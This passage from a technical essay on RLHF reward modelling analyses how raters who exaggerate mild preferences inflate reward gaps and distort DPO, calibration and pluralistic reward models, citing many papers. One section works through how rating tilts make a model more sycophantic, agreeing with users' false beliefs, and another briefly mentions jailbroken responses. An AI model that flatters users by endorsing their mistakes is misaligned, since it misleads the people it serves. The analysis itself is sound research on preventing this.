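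Honest raters eventually meet Ford's condition, because every response has some chance of beating every other. Raters who all rank the responses in the same order and always choose the favored one never meet it. But raters who always choose their favorite can meet it if they disagree about the order. In the earlier example, 60 raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. B never loses to C, but C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B, so the arrows form a loop. The fitted gap between B and C is only about 1.5, and the model predicts that B beats C 82% of the time.

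The problem can also arise when raters see each pair only once. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects Ford's condition with *separation* in logistic regression, where some set of weights predicts every outcome correctly and making the weights larger always improves the fit. If raters choose the more formal response in each of ten different pairs, they separate the data, and the weight on formality grows without limit. A few honest choices of the casual response would keep the weight finite. However, a network large enough to memorize individual pairs can separate honest labels too, so exaggeration does not cause all the inflation of rewards seen in practice.

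### What sets the scale when the labels don't

Real training always ends with finite rewards because something other than the labels stops them from growing. One possibility is a penalty on large rewards. Suppose developers add (λ/2)(r(A)² + r(B)²) to the loss, where λ is now the weight of the penalty and not the stretch factor from earlier. The best rewards are then g/2 and −g/2, and the gap solves

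w − σ(g) = λg/2.

| Pooled win rate w | No penalty | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.91 | 2.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.40 | 3.56 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.83 | 3.91 |

Cutting the penalty to a tenth of its value adds 0.02 to the reward gap when A wins 70% of the comparisons, because the labels determine the gap in that case. The same cut adds 1.9 when A wins every comparison, because the gap then depends on the penalty.

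Stopping training early has a similar effect. If each training step moves the gap by a tenth of the slope, a pair that A always wins has a gap of about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. With w = 0.7, the gap settles at 0.85 within a few hundred steps. A cap on the size of the model's weights also limits the gap.

Statisticians can also adjust the counts of wins and losses so that a finite fit always exists, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) does. One simple adjustment adds half a win to each side, which gives a gap of 3.0 for ten wins out of ten and 5.3 for a hundred out of a hundred. In all these cases, the reward gap for a mild preference that everyone exaggerates depends on settings that the developers probably chose for other reasons.

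### Deterministic preferences in DPO

An unlimited reward gap is a more immediate problem in DPO, which has no separate reward model. If raters always choose A over B, every training step that widens the gap also raises the policy's odds of writing A rather than B, and the loss keeps falling however large those odds become.

Azar and colleagues raised this objection to DPO in 2023. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) summarizes their point: when preferences are deterministic, the Bradley–Terry reward is undefined, and DPO ignores the KL penalty and overfits the data. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let h be the log of the factor by which training changes the policy's odds of writing the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss for a comparison is

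(h − 1/(2β))².

If A wins a share w of the comparisons, the best value of h for A over B is (2w − 1)/(2β), which can't exceed 1/(2β). With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the trained policy gives a response that wins every comparison 62% of the probability instead of 100%. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues found, in a small synthetic test, that DPO could overfit and IPO could avoid it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still lists DPO as prone to overfitting.

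IPO removes the infinity but not the effect of exaggeration. In the running example, always choosing A raises w from 0.52 to 0.55, so at β = 1, h rises from 0.02 to 0.05, a factor of 2.5. The Bradley–Terry gap grows by the same factor.

Other remedies work only if developers can see disagreement. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) regularizes DPO more when a pair's *soft score*, an estimate of how often people would prefer one response over the other, is uncertain. The score can come from averaging several annotators' votes. If all the annotators exaggerate the same mild preference, the average is 1, and the method treats the preference as certain. With a single binary label per pair, its loss is the same as standard DPO's.

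### Uniform and uneven stretching

If exaggeration multiplied every reward gap g by the same factor k, it would do little harm. The policy's odds depend on g/β, so multiplying β by k restores the original policy. Developers don't need to know k, since they can try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best responses.

Developers can also rescale the rewards. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) rescaled a published reward model whose scores implied near-unanimous agreement on most pairs. Two datasets with finer ratings suggested that many preferences are weak, so they divided every reward gap by 20/3. A predicted choice rate of 99% then becomes 67%. The inflated scores may have had causes other than exaggeration, but if every gap is inflated by the same factor, dividing by a constant corrects it whatever the cause.

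Exaggeration is uniform only in special cases, for example when all raters share the same utilities and stretch them by the same factor. Always choosing the favored response is not uniform, because it turns honest rates of 0.55 and 0.90 both into 1. Even one rater who does this on every pair stretches the pool's reward gaps unevenly. In the running example, the rater widens the gap from 0.08 to 0.20 when the other raters are evenly split, but from 2.51 to 3.06 when they choose A 95% of the time. Dividing all rewards by 2.5 would correct the first gap but shrink the second to 1.2, less than half its honest value.

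Exaggeration can also be concentrated on certain prompts or topics. Suppose that on one prompt every rater has p = 0.7 and answers honestly, so w = 0.70. On another prompt, preferences are just as mild, but 95% of the labels come from raters with p = 0.7 who always choose A, and 5% come from raters with p = 0.3 who always choose B. Honest answers would have given w = 0.68, but exaggeration raises it to 0.95.

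| Prompt | w | Gap g | Policy's share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Exaggerating raters | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.997 |

No single value of β gives the right share on both prompts. Raising β to about 3.5 brings A's share on the exaggerated prompt back to 0.70, but lowers it on the honest prompt to 0.56. The size of the distortion depends heavily on the share of labels that come from dissenters. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, the gap would be 4.60. With no dissenters, the penalty or the length of training would determine the gap.

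Exaggeration on one prompt can also affect the honest one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, describe the policy's task as maximizing average reward while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over prompts, within a fixed limit. The prompts therefore share a divergence budget. Suppose this budget is just enough to give A a share of 0.70 on both prompts when all raters are honest. If the raters on one prompt exaggerate, the best policy uses most of the budget there. A's share rises to 0.77 on that prompt and falls to 0.58 on the honest one, even though its raters didn't change their answers.

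Developers could rescale the rewards separately for each prompt, for instance by dividing them by their standard deviation. This would make the two prompts in the table match, but it would also remove real differences in preference strength. A prompt where one response is dangerous would end up with the same spread of rewards as a prompt where the responses differ only in tone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* standardizes rewards this way to compare their sizes across prompts, but uses unscaled rewards to calculate how the policy changes.

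### How optimization amplifies an uneven stretch

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows how a tilt in the labels carries through to the policy. The paper considers a behavior that a response either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. When β is large, training changes the frequency of that behavior by about

f(1 − f) × Δ / β,

where f is its frequency under the reference policy and Δ is the average reward of responses with the behavior minus the average reward of those without it. Training makes the behavior more common if Δ is positive. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, Δ equals the average log-odds with which agreeing responses beat correcting ones. Raters who exaggerate change these log-odds directly.

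Exaggeration can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user half the time. In four fifths of these cases, agreeing is harmless, and every rater prefers agreement with p = 0.52. In the other fifth, agreeing is misleading, and every rater prefers the correction with p = 0.7. Raters compare each kind of agreeing response only with corrections. If all raters answer honestly, Δ is 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.85 = −0.11, and training at β = 1 reduces agreement from 50% to 48.8%.

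Now suppose that a tenth of the labels come from raters who always choose their favored response, on both kinds of comparison. Harmless agreement now wins 56.8% of the time instead of 52%, and misleading agreement wins 27% instead of 30%. Δ becomes 0.02, and training raises agreement to 53.0%. These raters exaggerate their preference for corrections too, but they exaggerate their mild preference for agreement more, and it affects more responses.

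With a smaller β, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh many with moderate ones. In the paper's example, all responses with the behavior have a reward of 1, and those without it mostly have a reward of 0 but occasionally a high reward R. Suppose 5% of the responses without the behavior have the reward R. If R is 1.5, training favors the behavior until β falls to about 0.17. If exaggeration raises R to 5, training works against the behavior once β falls below about 1.8.

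The paper also tests whether the direction of a reward tilt predicts how the policy changes. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, the researchers generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the link from reward to behavior, but the researchers had no record of individual raters' answers, so exaggeration is only one possible cause of the tilt. Picking the top response also depends only on the order of the rewards, so the test doesn't measure the effect of stretching them.

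If developers know which behavior the labels favor, they can correct for it without rescaling everything. The paper derives the smallest change that stops training from increasing the behavior, a fixed penalty on every response that shows it. In the example with exaggerating raters, a penalty of 0.12 on agreeing responses would return agreement to 50% at β = 1. The method requires a reliable way to detect the behavior, and it does not correct any distortion among the agreeing responses.

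### Experiments with hard and softened labels

Aouad and colleagues compared always choosing the better response with sampling honestly. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label 300,000 pairs in two ways. In one version, the response with the higher reward always won, and in the other, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The two versions differed on 33.6% of the labels, so honest sampling chose the better response about 66% of the time on average, close to the running example. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on each version and used them to select or reweight responses.

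With both kinds of labels, the best achievable reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship fitted a little better with labels that always favored the better response (R² of 0.992 against 0.951 for the smallest model, when selecting the top response). Always choosing the better response therefore doesn't prevent a reward model from finding good answers, and in theory the model needs fewer comparisons to learn their order. But the researchers didn't report how the size of the learned rewards changed. A single reward model also supplied all the labels, so there was no disagreement, and the degree of exaggeration didn't vary between prompts.

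Hard labels, which record only the winner, don't cause inflation on their own if their proportions are right. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) trained image classifiers with labels from many people per image. Training on hard labels in the same proportions as the people's answers gave almost the same predicted probabilities as training on the proportions themselves. The mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.019 for both, but 0.082 when the study replaced every answer with the majority's choice. Majority labels resemble labels from raters who all exaggerate the same mild preference, because in both cases the minority answers disappear. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained language models to predict how often people prefer a response, and found that reinforcement learning on binary labels made better use of a fixed annotation budget than supervised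 training on probabilities.

The strongest evidence of inflated rewards comes from Liu and colleagues' 2024 work on graded labels. They used the rescaled reward model described above to assign a probability to each pair, then trained small Llama and Gemma models on different kinds of labels. When they sampled binary labels from the probabilities, the Gemma model's predictions had a loss of 0.571, almost the same as the 0.570 from training on the exact probabilities. Its accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons was 82.4%, against 87.0% with the exact probabilities. This suggests that sampled binary labels are noisier but leave the scale of the reward about right.

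A second experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to testing exaggeration, though it wasn't designed to. Their sampling rule labels each pair as either a tie or a win for the favored response, so a training set without ties contains only wins for the favored response, as it would if every rater exaggerated. With 32,768 training pairs, the Gemma model's test loss was 0.58 when half the pairs were ties and 6.48 when none were. Guessing 50% for every pair would give 0.69. If every test pair had an honest rate of 0.7, a loss of 6.48 would require reward gaps of around 20, instead of the 0.85 that matches that rate.

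Ranking accuracy fell only slightly. The Gemma model trained without ties ranked 93.6% of familiar pairs correctly, against 95.3% when half the pairs were tied, and the two did about equally well on unfamiliar pairs. The Llama model's loss also rose sharply, from 0.33 with a quarter of the pairs tied to 1.04 with none. But 0.33 is lower than its loss when trained on the exact probabilities, so the two experiments probably used different test labels for Llama. Pairs with strong preferences were also less likely to be ties, so they made up more of the set without ties. That would widen the reward gaps somewhat, but not enough to make the predictions far worse than guessing.

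Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents infinite gaps, but training can still push rewards to the ends of that range. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single unbounded score with a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. Its training objective pushes the chosen response toward the top rating and the rejected one toward the bottom. If every rater exaggerated a mild preference, the two responses would therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale. The paper also added labels marking responses as good, normal or bad, which raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so these gains don't show whether the sizes of the rewards improved.

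*Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example of softened labels, used a language model instead of people to judge which responses were less harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before judging, its probabilities tended to be close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, and found that training without this limit produced more extreme responses. The limit reduces the largest possible reward gap on a pair from infinity to 0.41. It also treats a 99% judgment the same as a 60% one, so it removes real differences in strength along with the overconfidence.

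Raters who choose between A and B don't state a probability that developers could limit. The nearest equivalent is to soften every label equally, for instance by counting each choice of A as 60% for A and 40% for B. On the two prompts in the earlier table, this reduces the gaps from 0.85 and 2.94 to 0.16 and 0.36. The exaggerated gap is then 2.3 times the honest one instead of 3.5 times, but the honest gap also shrinks to about a fifth of its original size.

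## What exaggeration does to calibration

A reward gap predicts how often raters will choose one response over another. If A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, the model predicts that raters will choose A 70% of the time. A reward model is *calibrated* if such predictions match raters' choices. For example, among all the pairs where it gives the favored response a probability of 0.7, raters should choose that response 70% of the time.

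The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average prediction c in each bin with the observed frequency f. They then average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |f_m − c_m|, summed over the bins m.

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions average 0.55 and come true 52% of the time, and the other 40 average 0.90 and come true 80% of the time. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058.

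Preference datasets usually store the winner in a fixed position, which matters when measuring calibration. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item always comes second, so the plots of predicted against observed frequency cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts each pair in both orders.

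A model can have a low ECE and still predict poorly. If every pair counts in both orders, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures can reward any predictor that always returns the average. The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), penalizes such a model, but it is usually above zero even when calibration is perfect. If every rater chooses A 70% of the time, the lowest possible score is 0.21.

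### What developers use the probabilities for

According to *RewardUQ*, developers can use uncertainty estimates to discard or penalize uncertain rewards while training the policy, and to choose which pairs to label next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds routing and safety gating to these uses, and recommends an extra calibration step before using reward scores for them.

Exaggeration misdirects decisions based on predicted preferences. Suppose developers request more labels for the pairs whose predictions are closest to 0.5. If every rater has p = 0.7 and answers honestly, the prediction is 0.7 and the pair may get more labels. If they all exaggerate, the prediction is close to 1 and the pair is unlikely to get more. A filter that removes doubtful pairs would also keep it.

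Uncertainty estimates don't solve this. The models in *RewardUQ* put upper and lower bounds on each probability, but the bounds represent only uncertainty from limited data. In the running example (s = 0.1, q = 0.5, p = 0.7), more labels from the same raters narrow the bounds around the exaggerated win rate of 0.55 until they exclude the unexaggerated rate of 0.52.

### Why held-out labels don't reveal exaggeration

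Developers test calibration by training on some of the labels and comparing the model's predictions with the rest. *RewardUQ* defines good calibration as agreement with the true preference probabilities, but notes that these are unknown in practice, so researchers use the observed frequencies instead. If a rater exaggerates, both sets of labels contain the exaggeration.

| Who exaggerates | Prediction | Held-out labels | Honest answers would give | Error against labels | Error against honest answers |
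|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, others split (q = 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.03 |
| One rater, others agree (q = 0.95) | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Every rater, all with p = 0.7 | close to 1 | 1 | 0.70 | close to 0 | about 0.30 |

In all three cases the model passes the test. It is calibrated to the labels, but not to the preferences behind them.

Exaggeration can even improve the test results. In the last row, the model could do no better than 70% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.21 with honest labels. With exaggerated labels, its accuracy is 100% and its Brier score is close to zero. A developer who judged batches of labels by how well a model predicts them would conclude that the exaggerated batch was better.

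Comparing the model's prediction with other raters' labels shows that one rater's labels are unusual, but not whether that rater is exaggerating or honestly has a strong preference. If developers compare the prediction of 0.55 with the other raters' labels, they find a difference of five points. An honest rater with p = 0.7 would cause a difference of two points, but an honest rater with p = 0.99 would cause a difference of almost five.

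With three or more responses, exaggeration sometimes causes errors that held-out labels reveal. In the earlier example, 60 raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the favored response. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, A beats C 78% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. The observed rates are 60%, 60% and 100%, so each prediction is wrong by 18 points. Ten bins would show these errors, but a single bin from 0.75 to 1 would hide the last two because they cancel exactly.

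*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies distortions of this kind. The theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues covers how pooled training orders the responses. The newer paper also covers the fitted values, which matter to anyone who reads probabilities from them. These errors are not specific to exaggeration, because the data and the errors would be identical if the 100 raters had such strong preferences that they honestly chose their favored response every time.

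### Why one temperature can't repair it

A standard fix for miscalibrated models is *temperature scaling*. Developers divide every reward gap by one number, the temperature, chosen to make the predictions fit held-out labels. If those labels come from the same exaggerating raters, the predictions already fit, so the best temperature is 1.

Even if developers had honest labels for this step, a single multiplier could not correct both pairs, because the stretching is uneven. The right multiplier for the gap would be 0.40 when the other raters are evenly split and 0.82 when they choose A 95% of the time. Applying 0.40 to both pairs would lower the second prediction from 0.955 to 0.77, although honest answers would give 0.925. Applying 0.82 to both would leave the first prediction at 0.54, while honest answers would give 0.52, so it would remove less than a third of the error.

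Sometimes no positive multiplier can correct the gap. If the others choose A 47% of the time, honest answers give a win rate of 0.493 and a gap of −0.03. Exaggeration raises the win rate to 0.523 and the gap to 0.09. Dividing by a temperature can bring that gap closer to zero, but can't make it negative.

Even a flexible curve fitted to honest labels can't always recover the honest rate from the model's prediction, because the same prediction can need different corrections. Suppose the other raters are evenly split on two pairs. On the first, the remaining rater has p = 0.7 for A but exaggerates by always choosing it. On the second, A corrects an obvious spelling mistake in B, and the rater honestly chooses A every time. The model predicts 0.55 for both pairs, but the honest rates are 0.52 and 0.55, respectively.

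### Unsure raters and divided raters

A pooled win rate of 0.5 can mean that every rater is unsure, or that half are sure of A and half are sure of B. The table compares four pools. The last column shows how much utility the raters who prefer B lose if the policy always writes A.

| Raters | Pooled win rate | A rater repeats their own answer | Loss to those who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
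| Half have p = 0.55 and half 0.45, all honest | 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.20 |
| The same raters, all exaggerating | 0.5 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Half have p = 0.99 and half 0.01, all honest | 0.5 | 98% | 4.60 |

In the second and third rows, the fitted gap is zero with or without exaggeration, and the prediction of 0.5 is correct for honest answers. But exaggeration makes the records of raters who hardly care look like those of raters who sharply disagree. Without rater labels, a pooled model can't distinguish any of the four rows.

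If everyone is nearly indifferent between two responses, the policy can write either one. If half the users strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, it might be better to ask users what they want or to offer both.

Asking for rankings instead of pairwise comparisons would distinguish some of these cases. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) gives an example with three responses. All six possible orders are equally common in the population, but the model assigns a third of the probability to one order, a third to its exact reverse, and splits the rest among the other four. In both, each response beats each of the others half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated on pairs, yet it implies two opposed groups that don't exist. Full rankings would reveal this error, but not whether an evenly mixed population consists of people with different fixed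 orders or people who each rank at random.

### Models that represent disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single reward with a distribution of scores for each response, which can represent disagreement. On a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, their method detected the conflict between the two goals without data on which instruction each rater had followed. Penalizing responses with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to prefer *jailbroken* responses, in which a user had tricked a chatbot into answering a harmful request.

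That is good evidence that the spread of scores can reveal a real conflict. But their framework treats one rater's random errors and differences between raters as the same kind of hidden information, so a wide spread doesn't show which caused it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes using the shape of the distribution to tell whether annotators disagree (two peaks) or the comparison is ambiguous (one wide peak). Pairwise labels constrain this shape only weakly. If B is always rated 5, A wins half the time whether it is rated 4 and 6 equally often or 1 and 10 equally often. More labels on this pair can't distinguish the two cases, though comparisons with other responses may.

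*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward functions and weights them, aiming for the total weight of those that prefer response A to equal the share of annotators who prefer it. The paper doesn't try to recover the real groups of annotators, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same choice rates. It proves that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error allowed.

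The researchers tested ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets. Ensembles of two to four models often had a lower error than any single reward that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The single reward is a weak baseline here because it counts as a certain vote for the majority's choice. If 70% of annotators prefer A, it has a squared error of 0.09 on that pair, while a Bradley–Terry model that predicts 0.7 has an error of zero. The stronger argument for the ensemble is that each reward function can train a separate policy, and the functions did rank responses differently.

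The method assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair. If every rater instead has probability p = 0.7 of preferring A and samples honestly, 30% of the weight goes to reward functions that prefer B, and developers would train policies for a minority that doesn't exist. If the same raters always choose A, all the weight correctly goes to reward functions that prefer A. So for this method, always choosing the favored response is the honest way to answer. But it loses preference strength, because the ensemble is the same whether half the raters prefer B slightly or strongly.

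Small panels also make the match harder to measure. With n annotators per pair, even a perfect ensemble has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.05 at p = 0.7 with four annotators. If all four exaggerate, this error disappears, which again makes the results look better. In MultiPref, with four annotations per pair, the average majority share was 63%. Four annotators choosing at random would average 69%, so the researchers probably counted ties or slight preferences as less than a full vote.

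Dividing raters into known groups doesn't avoid the problem either. In the earlier example, 60 raters would honestly choose A 55% of the time and 40 would choose it 5% of the time. If everyone exaggerates, a separate model for each group predicts rates near 100% and 0%. These predictions match each group's held-out labels, but they differ from the honest rates by about 45 and 5 points. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also objects to grouping because people who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and small groups may not provide enough data.

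### Asking the same question twice

Since the four pools with a win rate of 0.5 differ in how often raters repeat their own answers, repeated questions seem a natural way to detect exaggeration. Preference datasets seldom include them, so developers would have to collect them.

An honest rater with p = 0.7 repeats an answer 58% of the time, so the chance of matching on ten such pairs in a row is 0.4%. A rater who matches on all ten is almost certainly not sampling at that rate. But the developer doesn't know p, and the chance is 14% at p = 0.9 and 82% at p = 0.99.

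Even if developers knew that a preference was mild, a rater who always gave the same answer to a repeated pair wouldn't necessarily be exaggerating. Some people may settle on an answer and keep it, and others may remember the pair. Suppose that of 100 raters with mild preferences, 60 waver, 30 are naturally consistent and 10 exaggerate to influence the model. After ten pairs have each been shown twice, about 40 raters will have answered every pair consistently, and 30 of them had no strategic motive. Waiting several days before repeating a pair makes raters less likely to remember it, but it doesn't separate naturally consistent raters from strategic ones.

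A better clue would be how a rater's consistency varies from pair to pair. When pairs are repeated, a rater who samples honestly will often reverse their answer on close pairs and rarely on clear ones, while an exaggerator will give the same answer on both kinds. The limited data from repeated comparisons showed a difference in the expected direction, but it could have been chance. Naturally consistent raters would still look like exaggerators.

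A rater who knows about the check can also evade it. If the rater with p = 0.7 answers as if their preference were twice as strong, they still achieve almost half the effect of constant choice but repeat their answer only 74% of the time. Developers would need about 40 repeated pairs, all known to be equally close, to distinguish this from the honest rate of 58% with reasonable confidence. At three times the true strength, the rater achieves three quarters of the effect and repeats their answer 86% of the time.

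Asking raters the same question more than once is more useful for showing whether they change their own answers or disagree with each other. Even then, raters who always answer consistently may look divided only because they exaggerate their preferences.

### How well calibrated current reward models are

*RewardUQ* trained several kinds of reward model on about 62,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark. It examined calibration in detail for two model sizes, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the ECE was below 0.1 with every method. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, and those further from 0.5 tended to be slightly overconfident. The paper attributes the diminishing gains from larger models to greater overconfidence.

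Exaggeration could easily go unnoticed when the ECE is just under 0.1. Thies and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of a high error on pairs. In the running example, exaggeration moves the prediction by only 0.03, which would be hard to notice among errors near 0.1 even with honest labels.

Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each question has four responses and one is correct. They converted the four rewards into probabilities that each response is the best, and compared these probabilities with how often the responses were the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for recognizing off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness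 in mathematics because a small mistake can make an answer completely wrong.

The printed formula divides each reward by the sum of all four, but Bradley–Terry rewards should be exponentiated first. The calculation needs checking, because if it followed the printed formula, adding a constant to every reward would change the measured calibration.

Both benchmarks test whether a model's confidence matches how often it picks the designated answer, not whether 70% of people would choose a response when the model predicts 0.7. On questions with one correct answer, careful raters should choose it nearly every time, so they can't exaggerate their preference much. Inflated reward gaps would be easiest to spot in RewardBench 2's Ties category, where several answers are correct and two equally good ones should receive almost the same reward. Thies and colleagues excluded that category because it didn't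 fit their four-response format.

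## Ways of asking and aggregating that weaken the incentive

Developers can change the question they ask raters or how they combine the answers. Some changes remove the gain from exaggeration, so a rater can do no better than answer honestly, while others only cap it.

### Asking for a grade

The most direct remedy is to ask how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) had annotators mark either of two responses as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or mark both as too poor to compare. The researchers offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. With this scale, a rater can express a mild preference in a single answer, without having to choose the other response some of the time.

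To use the grades, the researchers multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss of each comparison by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

−m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This has the same effect as entering the comparison m times. For a single pair, the fitted gap becomes the log of A's total grade points divided by B's. Suppose developers applied this loss to every rater's answers separately. In the running example (s = 0.1, q = 0.5, p = 0.7), if the other raters always answer "slightly better" and split evenly, the rater's options are:

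| Rater's answers | Rater's share of the grade points | Weighted win rate of A | Reward gap g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seven times in ten, "slightly better" | 10% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Always A, "slightly better" | 10% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Always A, "better" | 18% | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Always A, "much better" | 25% | 0.625 | 0.51 |

Grades therefore give this rater more room to exaggerate than plain choices do, although the top grade still limits the gain.

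Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators grade each pair, then trained on the rounded average of the three most similar grades. With four annotators, a single "much better" alongside three grades of "slightly better" has no effect. With three annotators, every grade counts, so the same exaggeration raises the rounded average from 1 to 2, which doubles the pair's weight.

The averaging can also discard sincere strong preferences. If three annotators find A slightly better and two find B much better, the dataset drops the two and records a slight preference for A, although the average of all five grades favors B. The researchers also discarded pairs where the three remaining grades differed by more than two points or their average rounded to zero. A pair therefore survives only if all three grades favor the same response, so the training data contain no dissent that could keep the reward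 gaps finite. Their best model's rewards on a public benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, although the researchers had also extrapolated its weights beyond the end of training, which may have widened the range.

Annotators agreed moderately on the raw grades, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.878 after the researchers dropped outliers and discarded some pairs. They discarded about 10% of pairs because the grades differed too much and 22% because the grades averaged zero.

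The grades correlated at 0.90 with the differences between the helpfulness ratings that the same annotators had already given each response separately. Weighting by grade raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%, and from 92.7% to 93.7% when the model had first trained on the helpfulness ratings. Weighting made almost no difference in DPO training. These annotators had no evident stake in the trained model, so the results show that people can report preference strength, but not whether they would report it honestly if they stood to gain by exaggerating.

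### Strength relative to a rater's other answers

A rater who can call every preference strong has no reason to avoid exaggerating. Developers can remove this option by comparing each answer only with the same rater's other answers.

*ResponseRank* does this with indirect signs of strength, such as response time, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. Suppose a rater answers two comparisons, and the model's gaps in favor of the chosen responses are g₁ for the faster answer and g₂ for the slower one. Training maximizes

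e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × σ(g₂).

The first factor is large only if g₁ is well above both g₂ and zero. The second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. With a single comparison, the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Answering everything twice as fast changes nothing, because the order of response times stays the same. But a rater who knows the rule can answer quickly on the pairs they want to push and slowly on the rest. The method also puts no limit on the gaps, since the expression keeps rising as g₂ grows and g₁ stays further ahead. Raters can only claim a stronger preference on some pairs relative to others, but they can still exaggerate by always choosing the favored response.

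In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data. Real response times worked poorly on MultiPref, possibly because annotators there also had to state strengths and write justifications, which made them take longer to respond. Using stated strength (clear or slight) improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry, which could be chance. Only ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed gave a clear improvement, of 3.0 points.

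Agreement is also the signal that shared exaggeration distorts most. If four raters with p = 0.7 answer honestly, all four agree on about a quarter of such pairs. If they exaggerate, all four agree on every such pair, and these mild preferences move to the top of the ranking.

A related approach limits how much preference strength each rater can claim in total. *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) studies voters who face several yes-or-no proposals. Each voter has one regular vote per proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any one of them. Nobody gains by voting against their own preference, so the only strategic decision is where to put the bonus vote. If strength of feeling is distributed the same way on every proposal, the unique equilibrium is for everyone to put the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most.

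In reward training, developers could let each rater mark ten of every hundred comparisons as important and count those labels twice. Marking the pair in the running example would raise the gap from 0.20 to 0.37, which would raise the policy's share of A by four percentage points at β = 1 with an even reference policy. That increase is worth 0.035 to a rater with d = 0.85 and 0.09 to one with d = 2.2, so raters do best to save their limited marks for stronger preferences. In the earlier example, 60 raters mildly preferred A and 40 strongly preferred B, and A won the majority when everyone exaggerated. If the 40 mark this pair and the 60 use their marks elsewhere, B leads by 80 to 60. If 20 of the 60 mark it too, A and B tie at 80.

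The budget does not fully remove the incentive to vote strategically. In a large electorate, bonus votes make the count on a popular proposal more variable, so one more vote is less likely to decide it. Suppose half of all voters put their bonus vote on one proposal and a tenth put it on another, and a bonus vote is worth one regular vote. By Casella and Gelman's formula, a voter should then put their bonus vote on the popular proposal only if they care about it at least 39% more than the other.

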